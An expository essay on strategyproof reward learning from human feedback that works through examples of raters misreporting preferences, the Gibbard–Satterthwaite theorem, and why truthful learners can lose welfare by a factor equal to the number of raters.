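# Why strategyproof reward learners lose welfare in proportion to the number of rater types

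## What is a strategyproof reward learner, and how is its loss of welfare measured?

Developers train language models partly on human judgement, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. An algorithm turns many of these comparisons into a numerical reward, and developers then train the model to give answers that earn a high reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual method treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared standard. But sometimes people disagree because they want different things from a model. Fitting a reward then amounts to combining votes, which raises problems that voting theory has long studied.

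A rater is a person who compares answers and cares which model results. A reward learner is a rule that maps all the raters' reports to a policy, which is a way of choosing answers. It is strategyproof, or truthful, if no rater can ever do better by misreporting, which is a form of tactical voting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025, presented at NeurIPS) shows that in the worst case, any strategyproof learner yields k times less welfare than the best policy, where k is the number of raters.

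### The model

Each of k raters marks the better answer in n fixed pairs. The learner then produces one policy for all the raters, with no personalised models. Kleine Buening and colleagues also treat many prompts and tasks with several steps, but a single prompt with m possible answers is enough to show how the bound arises. A policy is then a list of m probabilities, one for each answer.

Each answer a has a known feature vector φ(a), a list of d numbers that describe it. For a language model these could be the internal representation that a pretrained network computes just before its final output, a reading that Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest. Rater i has a reward vector θᵢ, also d numbers, and values an answer at the weighted sum of its features:

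rᵢ(a) = θᵢ · φ(a)

The linear formula can still fit any list of m rewards if every answer has its own feature. The model also requires each reward vector to have length at most B and each feature vector to have length at most L.

Raters answer with some noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption in this field, rater i prefers a to b with probability

exp(rᵢ(a)) / (exp(rᵢ(a)) + exp(rᵢ(b)))

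A rater who values a at 3/4 and b at 1/2 therefore picks a about 56 per cent of the time. The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves them unchanged. This will matter when we measure losses.

Standard training pools all raters' comparisons and fits a single reward to them. The learners that Kleine Buening and colleagues examine keep each rater's data separate and estimate a reward vector for each person. With many comparisons over sufficiently varied pairs, the estimate converges to the reward vector the rater used to answer, which may not be the rater's true one.

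### What truthfulness requires

A rater in this model does not lie one label at a time. They choose a reward vector, true or false, and then answer every comparison as a person with that vector would, noise included. Write Jᵢ(π) for rater i's expected reward under policy π, computed with their true vector. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a learner strategyproof if, for every rater i, every false vector and every possible set of data from the other raters,

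E[Jᵢ(π) when i answers from the true vector] ≥ E[Jᵢ(π) when i answers from the false one]

The expectation is over the noise in rater i's labels and any randomness in the policy. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every possible set of data from the other raters. Honesty has to be a best choice even if the others lie or answer at random, so a rater never needs to guess what they are doing. Game theorists call such a choice a weakly dominant strategy. A looser version, ε-strategyproofness, allows a rater to gain at most ε from lying.

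Kleine Buening and colleagues have raters choose a reward vector rather than the labels themselves, to keep noise correction separate from strategy. Suppose a rater prefers a, but Bradley–Terry noise produces a label for b. If raters could choose labels, flipping this one back would count as manipulation, even though it brings the data closer to what the rater wants. The definition also excludes some lies, such as cyclic labels that fit no reward vector. This makes the requirement easier to meet, so a proof that meeting it reduces welfare is a stronger result.

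*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the model, in which raters report their vectors directly instead of giving labels. Strategyproofness then means that a rater never does better by reporting a false vector than by reporting the true one. The two settings are roughly equivalent when data is unlimited and well spread, and the examples below assume such data.

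Neither setting involves payments. Other researchers have designed payments that make honesty worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Their learner can reward an honest rater only through the policy itself.

A developer might want a strategyproof learner because raters can misreport their preferences to influence the result. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, so the paper treats the collection of feedback as a design problem. A rater with a political cause might overstate how bad the opposing answers are. The concern applies to ordinary pooled training too, which tends to rank answers as the Borda count does. This voting rule scores an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, and it is open to tactical voting. However, Wojtowicz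 and colleagues prove that pooled training is strategyproof in one idealised case, with noiseless labels.

A strategyproof learner lets the developer treat reports as honest. It also protects people who answer honestly out of habit from those who have worked out how the system combines answers. A learner that isn't strategyproof can maximise welfare according to the reports and still choose a bad policy if the reports are false.

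### Measuring the loss

Welfare is the average of the raters' expected rewards:

W(π) = (J₁(π) + … + Jₖ(π)) / k

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population the model will serve, so this average also measures that population's welfare. Welfare is linear in the policy's probabilities, so no lottery over answers can beat the best single answer. The optimal policy, π*, therefore gives the answer with the highest average reward.

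If a learner produces policy π instead of the optimal policy π*, we can measure the lost welfare in two ways. The suboptimality is the difference W(π*) − W(π). The approximation ratio is W(π) / W(π*), which is 1 for an optimal policy and falls as the policy gets worse. The loss factor is the inverse of the worst-case approximation ratio, so a learner whose ratio is 1/5 at worst has a loss factor of 5.

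Suboptimality and the approximation ratio can make the same loss look very different in size. If the optimal welfare is 0.10 and the achieved welfare is 0.02, the suboptimality is 0.08, which looks small if rewards can go as high as 1. But the approximation ratio is 0.2, which means four fifths of the available welfare is lost. Adding 1 to every rater's reward for every answer changes none of the comparisons and leaves the suboptimality at 0.08, but it raises the ratio to 1.02/1.10, or about 0.93, a loss of only about 7 per cent.

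The loss factor is meaningful only once the zero point of the reward scale is fixed, and comparisons cannot determine that point. Zhong and colleagues set it by adding a constant C₀, larger than BL, to every reward. As they point out, the constant cancels out of every comparison and only sets the scale for welfare. It keeps all rewards positive, but it also limits how large the loss factor can be. If C₀ is 2BL, every reward lies between BL and 3BL, so the loss factor cannot exceed 3, however many raters there are. The loss factor can therefore grow with k only on a scale where bad answers are worth close to zero.

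One such scale stretches or shrinks each rater's rewards so that their best answer is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0. Rewards on this scale, called unit-range rewards, give the ratio a definite meaning, but they require the moral assumption that someone who barely cares about the outcome counts as having as much at stake as someone who cares a great deal.

### How a rater gains by lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing learners are not strategyproof. The first, which they call Pessimistic Social Welfare, comes from Zhong and colleagues. It estimates each rater's vector separately, uses the data to build a set of plausible vectors around each estimate, and picks the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable vectors in those sets. With perfect estimates, no other vectors are plausible, so the learner picks the answer with the highest average reported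 reward.

Two raters have true vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has features (3/4, 0). Rater 1 considers reporting (1, −1).

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Rater 1, reward according to the false report | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average according to the reports | 1/4 | 3/8 |

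If both raters report honestly, the learner picks a. If rater 1 instead reports (1, −1), the learner picks b, which raises rater 1's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers rater 2's from 1/2 to 0. Welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8, a loss factor of 4/3 in this instance.

Rater 1 does prefer b to a, and the false report only overstates the margin, giving it as 3/4 instead of 1/4. With this report, rater 1 chooses b over a in about 68 per cent of comparisons, where an honest rater would do so in 56 per cent. A developer looking at the data would have a hard time telling this from a sincere strong opinion.

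Rater 1 can gain from overstating the margin without knowing anything about rater 2. With only two answers, if overstating changes the choice at all, it changes it to the answer rater 1 prefers. Rater 2 has the same incentive. If both overstate their margins to the same limit, their reports cancel and the learner faces a tie, without the information that would have led it to choose a.

The second learner, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), is designed to protect minorities whose wishes a single pooled reward would override. It learns a separate reward for each group and picks the policy that maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose the two answers and rater 1 are the same as before, but rater 2 has the vector (1/2, 1/2) and so values a at 1/2 and b at 3/8. Honest reports lead to a, which gives both raters 1/2. If rater 1 instead reports (1, −1), a appears to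 be worth nothing to them, so the learner switches to b and rater 1 again gains 1/4.

This second lie raises average welfare from 1/2 to 9/16, but it lowers the learner's own objective, the reward of the worst-off rater, from 1/2 to 3/8. So even if we know that a learner can be manipulated, we don't know how much the manipulation will reduce average welfare, or whether it will reduce it at all.

Kleine Buening and colleagues respond with a second construction, which makes the relative loss of welfare from a single lie as large as possible. Their general version has k raters and a small number ε. This example uses 11 raters, sets B and L to 1, and sets ε to 0.01. Ten raters have the vector (0.1, 0, 0) and care mildly about the first feature. Rater 1 has the vector (0, 1, 0) and cares only about the second. Answer a is (0.9999, 0, 0), which is almost purely the first feature. Answer b is (0,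 0.01, 0.99995), which has a little of the second feature and a lot of a third feature that no rater cares about.

If everyone reports honestly, the learner picks a, which is worth about 0.1 to each of the other ten raters and nothing to rater 1. Now suppose rater 1 reports (0, 0, 1), pretending to care only about the third feature. The reported rewards then add up to 0.99995 for b and 0.9999 for a, so the learner picks b. Rater 1 gains 0.01, but the other ten get nothing, and average welfare falls from about 0.091 to 0.0009, a factor of 100. Shrinking ε can make this factor arbitrarily large.

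In the published proposition, welfare falls from at least BL − 2ε to at most ε. These figures are sums over the raters, but the paper defines welfare as an average, so both need dividing by k. This leaves their ratio unchanged but shrinks the suboptimality by a factor of k. A single false report can shift the average reward of any one answer by at most 2BL/k, so it can mislead the learner about the difference between two answers by at most 4BL/k, which is very little with thousands of raters. Welfare in the example collapses in relative terms because the ten honest raters have such mild preferences that one rater reporting at full strength can match them all. Zhong and colleagues accept the finding and state that their own guarantees assume feedback from people who are not acting strategically.

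Putting every rater on the unit-range scale would block both lies that fool the averaging learner, but raters can still gain from other lies when there are more than two answers. With two answers, each rater's favourite is worth 1 and the other answer 0, so averaging amounts to counting votes and raters have nothing to overstate. Now suppose there are three answers, a, b and c, which rater 1 values at 1, 0.9 and 0, and rater 2 at 0.5, 1 and 0. Averaging picks b, with a welfare of 0.95. If rater 1 reports 1, 0.1 and 0 instead, the average for b drops to 0.55, and the learner picks rater 1's favourite, a, at 0.75. The false report keeps to the unit range and ranks all three answers honestly, misstating only the value of rater 1's second-best answer.

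## Why must a truthful learner ignore most of what raters tell it?

In the last example, rater 1 gained by misstating the value of a second-best answer. A learner that always settles on one answer can prevent this only if its choice doesn't depend on the value rater 1 reports for that second-best answer. Weymark (2004), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*, counts among the main lessons of research on strategyproof rules that a procedure "must ignore most of the information about individual preferences", because otherwise someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

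Suppose to begin with that the learner sees every reported reward vector exactly, as in the examples so far.

### Choosing from a menu

A rater's menu is the set of policies that rater could obtain by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. The other raters' reports determine the menu, and the rater's own report only selects from it. Economists also call this an "option set". Weymark traces the idea to work from the early 1980s and credits Barberà and Peleg's *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* (1990) with reviving interest in the whole subject by basing a proof on it.

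A rule is strategyproof exactly when every rater always receives their favourite policy from their menu. Barberà gives this as an alternative definition in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, and Wojtowicz and colleagues give a short proof of the equivalence for raters with linear rewards.

Every policy on a rater's menu is produced by some report the rater could send. If an honest report produced anything worse for the rater than the best policy on the menu, the rater could gain by sending the report that produces the best one. A strategyproof rule allows no such gain, so an honest report must already produce the best policy on the menu.

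Suppose instead that each rater always gets their favourite policy from a menu that their own report cannot change. A false report can only get them another policy from the same menu, which they would like no better, so they never gain by lying.

The averaging learner from the first example, which chose a when both raters were honest, fails this test. When rater 2 reports honestly, rater 1 can bring about either answer, so rater 1's menu contains both a and b. Rater 1 prefers b but gets a. Rater 2 prefers a, and rater 2's menu also contains both answers, because copying rater 1's report would switch the choice to b. Since the raters prefer different answers, the developer would have to remove an answer from at least one rater's menu to make the learner truthful.

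Majority voting between two answers shows how one outcome can be every rater's favourite from their own menu. Suppose two raters prefer a and one prefers b, so a wins. Either of the first two could make b win by switching their vote, so each has both answers on their menu and gets the one they prefer. The third rater can't change the result, so their menu contains only a, which is trivially their favourite from it.

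A truthful learner therefore uses very little of any one report. It ignores the report if the rater's menu has only one item, and otherwise uses only the part that identifies the rater's favourite item. A learner that always chooses a single answer can react to one rater in at most m different ways, even if that rater has labelled thousands of comparisons.

The menu principle isn't enough to identify which rules are truthful, because all k menus must yield the same policy at every combination of reports, and this is hard to achieve. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe listing all the truthful rules as a long-standing open problem for people who maximise expected reward, even when the outcomes are lotteries over a finite set of answers.

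### Why shouting louder cannot help

Two raters whose true vectors are θ and cθ, where c is a positive number, agree about everything except how much the differences between answers matter. If c is 10, the second rater cares ten times as much about every difference.

A rater's expected reward depends on a policy only through its average features, which are the features of each answer weighted by the probability of choosing it. Hold the other raters' reports fixed. Write x for the average features of the policy that follows the report θ, and y for those that follow the report cθ. Truthfulness has to hold for both raters, which gives two inequalities:

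θ · x ≥ θ · y

cθ · y ≥ cθ · x

The top line means that the rater with vector θ does not gain by claiming to have cθ, and the bottom line means the reverse. Dividing the bottom line by c gives θ · y ≥ θ · x. Together the two lines leave only one possibility:

θ · x = θ · y

So a rater gets the same expected reward at any volume. If every answer has its own feature, the same calculation works for adding a constant to all of a rater's rewards, because the constant cancels from both sides.

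A truthful learner loses welfare because it must ignore how strongly each rater prefers one option to another, and welfare depends on that strength. Suppose rater 1 prefers a, rater 2 prefers b, and each values the other's favourite at 0. In one case, a is worth 1 to rater 1 and b is worth 0.01 to rater 2. In another, the two values are swapped. Welfare is highest with a in the first case and with b in the second. But a truthful learner has to choose a with the same probability in both, because the cases differ only in the scale of each rater's rewards. If a rater could change that probability by reporting a different scale, this would change the rater's expected reward, and the rater would sometimes gain by misreporting. Whatever a developer thinks of the unit-range scale as a moral assumption, a truthful learner cannot give more influence to raters who care more.

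Wojtowicz and colleagues use this to construct a family of truthful rules. For every pair of answers the model must choose between, each rule records which answer a rater prefers but ignores how strongly the rater prefers it.

A weaker form of truthfulness does not recover the lost information. Under Bayesian incentive compatibility, honesty only has to be best on average, given what a rater expects the others to report. The two inequalities still hold if x and y are averages over the others' possible reports. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022), which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into votes, uses a similar argument to conclude that a Bayesian incentive compatible rule can use at most ordinal information, meaning rankings without strengths. By contrast, it finds that Pareto efficiency, the requirement that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, does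 need information about strengths.

Despite the scale argument, a learner that may use lotteries can still use some information about how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose a rater values three answers a, b and c at 1, v and 0. A learner that consults only this rater could offer a choice between b for certain and a coin flip between a and c. The coin flip is worth 1/2, so the rater takes b if v is above 1/2 and the coin flip if it is below. The rule is truthful, and its outcome depends on how good the middle answer is relative to the best and worst. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2018) studies rules that use relative strengths in this way. If v is exactly 1/2, the rater is indifferent between the two options, so the learner could let the scale of the rater's reported values break the tie. That would change the outcome for other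 people but never benefit the rater.

A deterministic truthful learner, which uses no lotteries, must also ignore the relative strengths of a rater's preferences and use only the ranking. Suppose two reports rank the answers in the same order, without ties, but lead the learner to choose different answers. Both reports agree on which of those two answers is better, so a rater whose honest report leads to the worse one would gain by sending the other report, and the learner would not be truthful.

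### Why there is no room for compromise

A learner restricted to rankings might still hope to find an answer that everybody can live with. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, rules this out under three conditions:

- The rule is deterministic, so the same reports always produce the same answer.
- At least three answers are attainable, meaning that each of them wins under some combination of reports.
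- Each rater may hold any ranking of the answers.

A strategyproof rule that meets these conditions is a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks one fixed rater's favourite among the attainable answers. The converse also holds, because a dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else has any influence, so *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the theorem as an "if and only if". The theorem is usually stated for rankings, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that it also holds for deterministic rules that ask how strongly raters prefer each answer. This fits the argument that such rules cannot use those strengths.

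Menus give a compact proof for two raters and three attainable answers, a, b and c.

If both raters rank a first, a wins. We can show this by starting from a pair of reports that makes a win and replacing rater 1's report with one that ranks a first. A rater with this new ranking could get a by sending the old report, so a truthful learner must also choose a when they send the new one. By the same argument, a still wins after we replace rater 2's report with one that ranks a first. The same holds for b and c.

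Next, consider the menu that rater 1's report leaves for rater 2. If rater 1 ranks a top, a is on the menu, because rater 2 can get it by ranking it top as well. The rest of the menu cannot depend on how rater 1 orders b and c. If b were on the menu under only one of the two orders, a rater 2 who ranked b first and a second would get b under that order and a under the other. Rater 1 likes a best, so they would report the order that removes b even if it was not their true order.

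The menu cannot hold exactly two answers either. Suppose it holds a and b whenever rater 1 ranks a top. Suppose also that rater 1's true ranking is a, c, b and rater 2's is c, b, a. Rater 2 prefers b to a, so b wins, which is rater 1's last choice. If rater 1 had claimed to rank c top, both raters would have agreed on c and it would have won, so rater 1 gains by lying. Swapping b and c rules out a menu of a and c.

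That leaves two possible menus, one with only a and one with all three answers. Likewise, when rater 1 ranks b or c top, the menu contains either that answer alone or all three. The menu must also be the same size whichever answer rater 1 ranks top. To see why, suppose it contained only a when rater 1 ranks a top, but all three answers when rater 1 ranks b top. If rater 1's true ranking were b, a, c and rater 2 ranked c top, rater 1 would get c by being honest but could get a, which it prefers, by ranking a top. So only two rules are truthful. Either the menu always contains just rater 1's favourite, which makes rater 1 the dictator, or it always contains all three answers, which makes rater 2 the dictator.

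The two-answer menus allowed compromise. One natural way for two raters to share a decision is for rater 1 to strike out their least favourite of three answers and rater 2 to choose between the other two. But suppose rater 1 ranks the answers a, b, c and rater 2 ranks them b, a, c. If rater 1 honestly strikes out c, rater 2 picks b. If rater 1 strikes out b instead, rater 2 picks a over c, which gives rater 1 their favourite answer.

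*Strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities*, an online tutorial, proves the same case by going through all 36 pairs of rankings that two people, Betty and Bill, could have when choosing the colour of a bike shed. After using agreement to settle the easy pairs, the proof reaches one where both people rank red last, but Betty prefers blue to yellow and Bill prefers yellow to blue. Whichever person the rule sides with here, it must side with the same person in every other disagreement, including those about red, to remain truthful.

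For larger groups, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* uses blocking coalitions, groups of voters who can keep one answer from winning by ranking another above it. Under a truthful rule where every answer can win, these coalitions form an ultrafilter. With finitely many voters, an ultrafilter consists of every group that contains one particular person, who is the dictator.

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) starts from a lemma that shows the welfare loss more directly. If every voter's favourite is either a or b, then a truthful rule that respects unanimous favourites must choose a or b. Suppose half the raters put a first and half put b first, and everyone values their own favourite at 1, c at 0.9 and the other side's favourite at 0. Choosing c would give an average welfare of 0.9, but the learner must choose a or b, which gives 0.5. Weymark examines a stronger property,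 "tops-only", under which the outcome depends only on each person's favourite among the attainable outcomes. Truthfulness implies this property in many settings, if people's possible preferences are varied enough.

Dropping any one of the theorem's three conditions allows truthful rules that are not dictatorships. A developer who shortlists two answers in advance and takes a majority vote has a truthful rule with no dictator, but it can never choose any other answer. If the rule may use lotteries but takes only rankings as input, Gibbard's later theorem also permits random mixtures of rules that consult one rater and rules that choose between two fixed answers. And if raters can hold only certain kinds of preferences, for instance because the answers lie along a line, taking a median can be truthful.

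In the linear model, the features determine which rankings are possible. If each answer has its own feature, raters can rank the answers in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this setup in their proof so that they can apply the theorem. With a single feature, the only strict rankings are from its highest value to its lowest and the reverse, so the theorem does not apply.

The theorem also does not carry over from answers to policies. Barberà and Peleg prove a version for infinitely many alternatives, but it requires that people may hold any continuous preferences over them. It therefore does not cover lotteries when raters maximise expected reward, because their range of preferences is much narrower. Weymark notes that such a rater's unique favourite lottery can only be one that picks a single outcome for certain.

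### With finite data, nothing is left

When the learner sees only a finite number of noisy labels, raters have a new reason to exaggerate.

Suppose one rater labels one pair of answers, and the learner picks whichever answer the label favors. The rater would have no reason to lie if it fully controlled the label. But labels are noisy, and a stronger preference produces fewer mistaken labels, so the rater gains by pretending to have one, as rater 1 does in the first example. If the learner instead picked the answer the label disfavors, raters would gain by reporting the opposite preference. The only truthful learner in this example ignores the label and picks answer a with the same probability either way.

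The same thing happens with any finite number of labels. Suppose a rater labels n pairs, which can produce 2ⁿ different sets of labels, and hold the other raters' data fixed. For each set of labels s, the learner produces a policy with average features x(s). If the rater answers from the vector θ, the expected outcome is

X(θ) = sum over all s of P(s | θ) × x(s)

where P(s | θ) is the probability that this rater produces the labels s. Each of these probabilities is a product of n Bradley–Terry probabilities, which change smoothly with θ, and the sum has finitely many terms. So X(θ) changes continuously as θ changes. At θ = 0 the rater is indifferent between all answers, and every label is a fair coin flip.

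The rest takes four steps:

1. By the scale argument, θ · X(θ) = θ · X(cθ) for every c between 0 and 1.
2. Let c shrink towards 0. Then cθ approaches 0, and by continuity X(cθ) approaches X(0). So θ · X(θ) = θ · X(0), which means that an honest rater does no better than one who flips coins.
3. Let η be any other vector the rater could report. Truthfulness gives θ · X(η) ≤ θ · X(θ), and by step 2 the right-hand side equals θ · X(0). So θ · (X(η) − X(0)) ≤ 0, and this holds for every θ in the ball of possible vectors.
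4. If X(η) − X(0) were not zero, the ball would contain a short vector θ pointing in the same direction, and for that θ the product in step 3 would be positive. So X(η) = X(0).

The expected outcome is therefore the same whatever the rater wants. If each answer has its own feature, X is the list of probabilities that the learner picks each answer, and the rater cannot change any of them. The policy may still vary with chance differences in the labels, but on average it does not depend on the rater's preferences. The same argument applies to every rater in turn, so the learner does no better than it would with no data.

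Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, prove a closely related result, that any truthful voting rule that meets a continuity condition can use only voters' rankings. Here, noisy labels guarantee continuity, and the learner can't use even the rankings, because a rater's vector may be arbitrarily short. As the vectors of two raters with opposite rankings shrink to 0, continuity forces their outcomes together.

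Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same incentive in ordinary pooled training, which they had shown to be truthful with noiseless labels. When labels have Bradley–Terry noise and every question gets the same mix of raters, a rater always gains by multiplying their vector by a number above 1. If nothing limits the length of a reported vector, no report is best, because a longer one would always do better.

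The derivation also applies to a learner proposed by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which takes a median of the raters' estimated vectors. They show that, under an added assumption about the available policies, this learner is exactly truthful when it is given the vectors directly. It is no longer exactly truthful when it has to estimate them from labels, which they attribute to estimation errors that can flip the sign of a median. A better estimator would not fix this. Their model allows any vector up to length B, including very short ones, so no learner with finite data can be exactly truthful and still respond to what raters want.

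This collapse is less alarming than it looks, because it depends on raters who hardly care. Lying gains a rater at most 2L times the length of their vector, where L is the maximum length of a feature vector, so a rater with a very short vector can gain almost nothing. Under ε-strategyproofness, which tolerates gains of up to ε, such raters satisfy the condition automatically, and we can no longer conclude anything by shrinking c to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues accept this looser standard for their median learner. With well-spread data, the most a rater can gain by lying to it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves that gain. In pooled training, the incentive to lie fades even faster as labels become more decisive. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the distance from a truthful rule then falls exponentially.

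The derivation fails in two situations. One is when the learner has unlimited data, because it can then identify even a very short vector exactly. It can treat cθ just like θ for every positive c, however small, and change its behaviour only at 0. The expected outcome is then not continuous at 0, so the second step fails. A learner that always picks one fixed rater's favourite behaves this way.

The argument also fails if all raters' vectors have the same known length, because raters then cannot exaggerate or understate how much they care. Suppose the answers have a single feature, 1 for a and 0 for b, and every rater's vector is either 1 or −1. A learner that follows one rater's label gives that rater their favourite answer about 73 per cent of the time if they are honest and 27 per cent if they lie, so the learner is truthful and uses the data.

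If preferences can be arbitrarily weak, an exactly truthful learner cannot learn anything from a finite set of noisy labels alone. The theorems on lost welfare below therefore assume that the learner observes each rater's reported rewards exactly.

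## How does ignoring reports turn into a loss of a factor k?

If a strategyproof learner doesn't randomize and has at least three possible answers to choose from, one rater determines its choice. That rater's favourite answer may be worth nothing to anyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this possibility to prove that any strategyproof learner has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k, and derive from this an approximation ratio of at most 1/k.

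For deterministic learners, the proof is a short argument by contradiction. Suppose some truthful learner always keeps its suboptimality below (k − 1)/k by a fixed margin. We could then use this learner to build a voting rule that violates the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so no such learner exists.

### From rankings to rewards

The theorem concerns rankings, while a reward learner works with numbers, so the proof needs a translation. Take any election in which k voters rank m alternatives. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn it into a reward-learning problem with a single prompt. Each alternative becomes an answer with its own feature, which means that a rater's reward vector is simply a list of m rewards. Each voter becomes a rater with these rewards:

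- 1 for their first choice
- 1 − δ for their second choice, where δ is a small positive number
- δ × (m − j) for the answer they rank in place j, from third place down

With four answers and δ = 0.01, a rater's rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0, in order of preference. The rater is almost as happy with their second choice as with their first, and gets almost nothing from the other two.

The voting rule converts the voters' rankings into these reward vectors, gives the vectors to the learner and elects the answer the learner chooses. If the learner is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. If a voter could get a better alternative by submitting a false ranking, then a rater could get a higher reward by reporting that ranking's vector, which is impossible with a strategyproof learner.

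Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so this argument uses only 24 of the infinitely many vectors that a rater could report. The same bound therefore holds even for a learner that prevents lies only among those 24 vectors.

The bound need not hold for a particular model whose features make some rankings impossible.

### Why the learner must be able to reach three answers

The theorem does not cover a learner that only ever chooses between two fixed answers, so we have to show separately that such a learner loses too much welfare.

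Suppose there are four answers and five raters, and the learner can only choose a1 or a2. All five raters rank the answers a3, a4, a1, a2. With δ = 0.01, a3 is worth 5 in total and a1 is worth 0.05, so the learner achieves at most a hundredth of the optimal welfare. The average reward falls short of the optimum by at least 0.99, which contradicts our assumption that the shortfall is always below 0.8. Shrinking δ brings the learner's fraction of the optimal welfare as close to zero as we like.

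The same reasoning applies whenever all raters share one ranking. The learner has to pick one of their top two answers, because every other answer is nearly worthless to all of them. If the learner could only ever pick from two answers, the raters could all rank two other answers highest, and the learner would have to pick a nearly worthless one.

This step needs at least four answers, since there must be two others to put on top. The published proof gives the condition as k ≥ 4, but it should be m ≥ 4, because k is the number of raters, which doesn't affect this step. With three answers the step fails as written, because any two of them include at least one of each rater's top two choices.

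A small change extends the proof to three answers. Suppose every rater values the same answer at 1 and all the others close to 0. The learner must choose the shared favourite, or it would lose almost all the welfare. Because a deterministic truthful learner responds only to rankings, it must still choose that answer when the raters value their second choice at 0.99. Every answer is therefore attainable, even if there are only three.

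The change also closes a smaller gap in the published proof, which assumes that a dictator gets their favourite among all answers. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only their favourite among the attainable answers. These favourites are the same if every answer is attainable.

The bound can fail when there are only two answers. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that a majority vote is then both truthful and optimal on the unit-range scale.

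### Five raters and one dictator

The voting rule is now truthful and has at least three attainable answers, so by the theorem it is a dictatorship. We call the dictator rater 1. We still need to find a set of rankings for which following rater 1 leads to low welfare.

Kleine Buening and colleagues let rater 1 rank the answers in the order of their numbers, while everyone else moves a1 from the top to the bottom. With five raters and four answers, rater 1 ranks them a1, a2, a3, a4, and the other four rank them a2, a3, a4, a1. Setting δ to 0.01 gives these rewards:

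| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Each of raters 2 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | 4.99 | 3.97 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.008 |

The best answer is a2, with a total of 4.99. The learner chooses a1, because rater 1 likes it best, and gets a total of 1. Its loss factor in this case is 4.99.

With k raters, a1 is worth 1 in total and a2 is worth k − δ. The ratio is 1/(k − δ), which approaches 1/k as δ shrinks. Their averages differ by (k − 1 − δ)/k, which approaches (k − 1)/k. So the learner cannot keep its suboptimality below (k − 1)/k by any fixed margin, which contradicts the assumption.

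If any of the other four raters had been the dictator, the learner would have picked a2 and lost no welfare. But the learner has to choose its dictator before it sees any reports, so it could choose the rater with unusual tastes.

### What the bound does and does not depend on

The 1/k in the corollary is a worst case, although Kleine Buening and colleagues don't say so there. When all the raters want the same answer, a dictatorship picks that answer, so its ratio is 1.

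The suboptimality and the ratio also depend on the scale of rewards in different ways. The ratio is 1 minus the suboptimality divided by the optimal welfare:

W(π) / W(π*) = 1 − (W(π*) − W(π)) / W(π*)

A suboptimality of (k − 1)/k gives a ratio of 1/k if the optimal average reward is 1, as it nearly is in the proof's example. If every reward were ten times as large, the optimum would be close to 10, and a suboptimality of 0.8 (the value for k = 5) would be a loss of only about 8 per cent. The corollary therefore relies on the example as well as on the theorem's inequality.

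The figure (k − 1)/k also holds only if reward vectors can be long enough. The vector (1, 0.99, 0.01, 0) has a length of about 1.41, so it exceeds the model's length limit if B is 1. Dividing every vector by 1.41 would satisfy the limit and reduce the suboptimality in the example from about 0.80 to 0.57, without changing the ratio.

The ratio depends on where we put zero, and the proof puts it at each rater's worst answer. Each rater's best answer is worth 1, so the rewards are already on the unit-range scale. All the raters also have the same four rewards in a different order, so rescaling them to have the same sum or the same length would multiply everyone's rewards by the same number and leave the ratio unchanged. The loss of a factor k therefore doesn't require some raters to care more than others.

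On the unit-range scale, a dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the optimal welfare. The dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to the dictator and at least 0 to everyone else, so its total is at least 1. No answer is worth more than 1 to anyone, so no total exceeds k. With three or more answers, this is the best guarantee that a deterministic truthful learner can give.

More data does not reduce the loss from truthfulness either, because the learner in the proof already knows every reported reward exactly. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that every learner, truthful or not, also loses some welfare to noisy labels, but that this loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater.

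Recruiting more raters makes the guarantee worse, because a single person still decides for all of them. With two raters, a dictatorship might achieve only half the optimal welfare, and with a hundred, only a hundredth. The suboptimality rises only from 0.5 to 0.99, because it cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Missing an answer that almost everyone likes

In the five-rater example, switching from a1 to a2 would lower rater 1's utility by only 0.01 and raise the utility of each of the other four raters by 1. The learner doesn't switch because it uses only rater 1's first choice.

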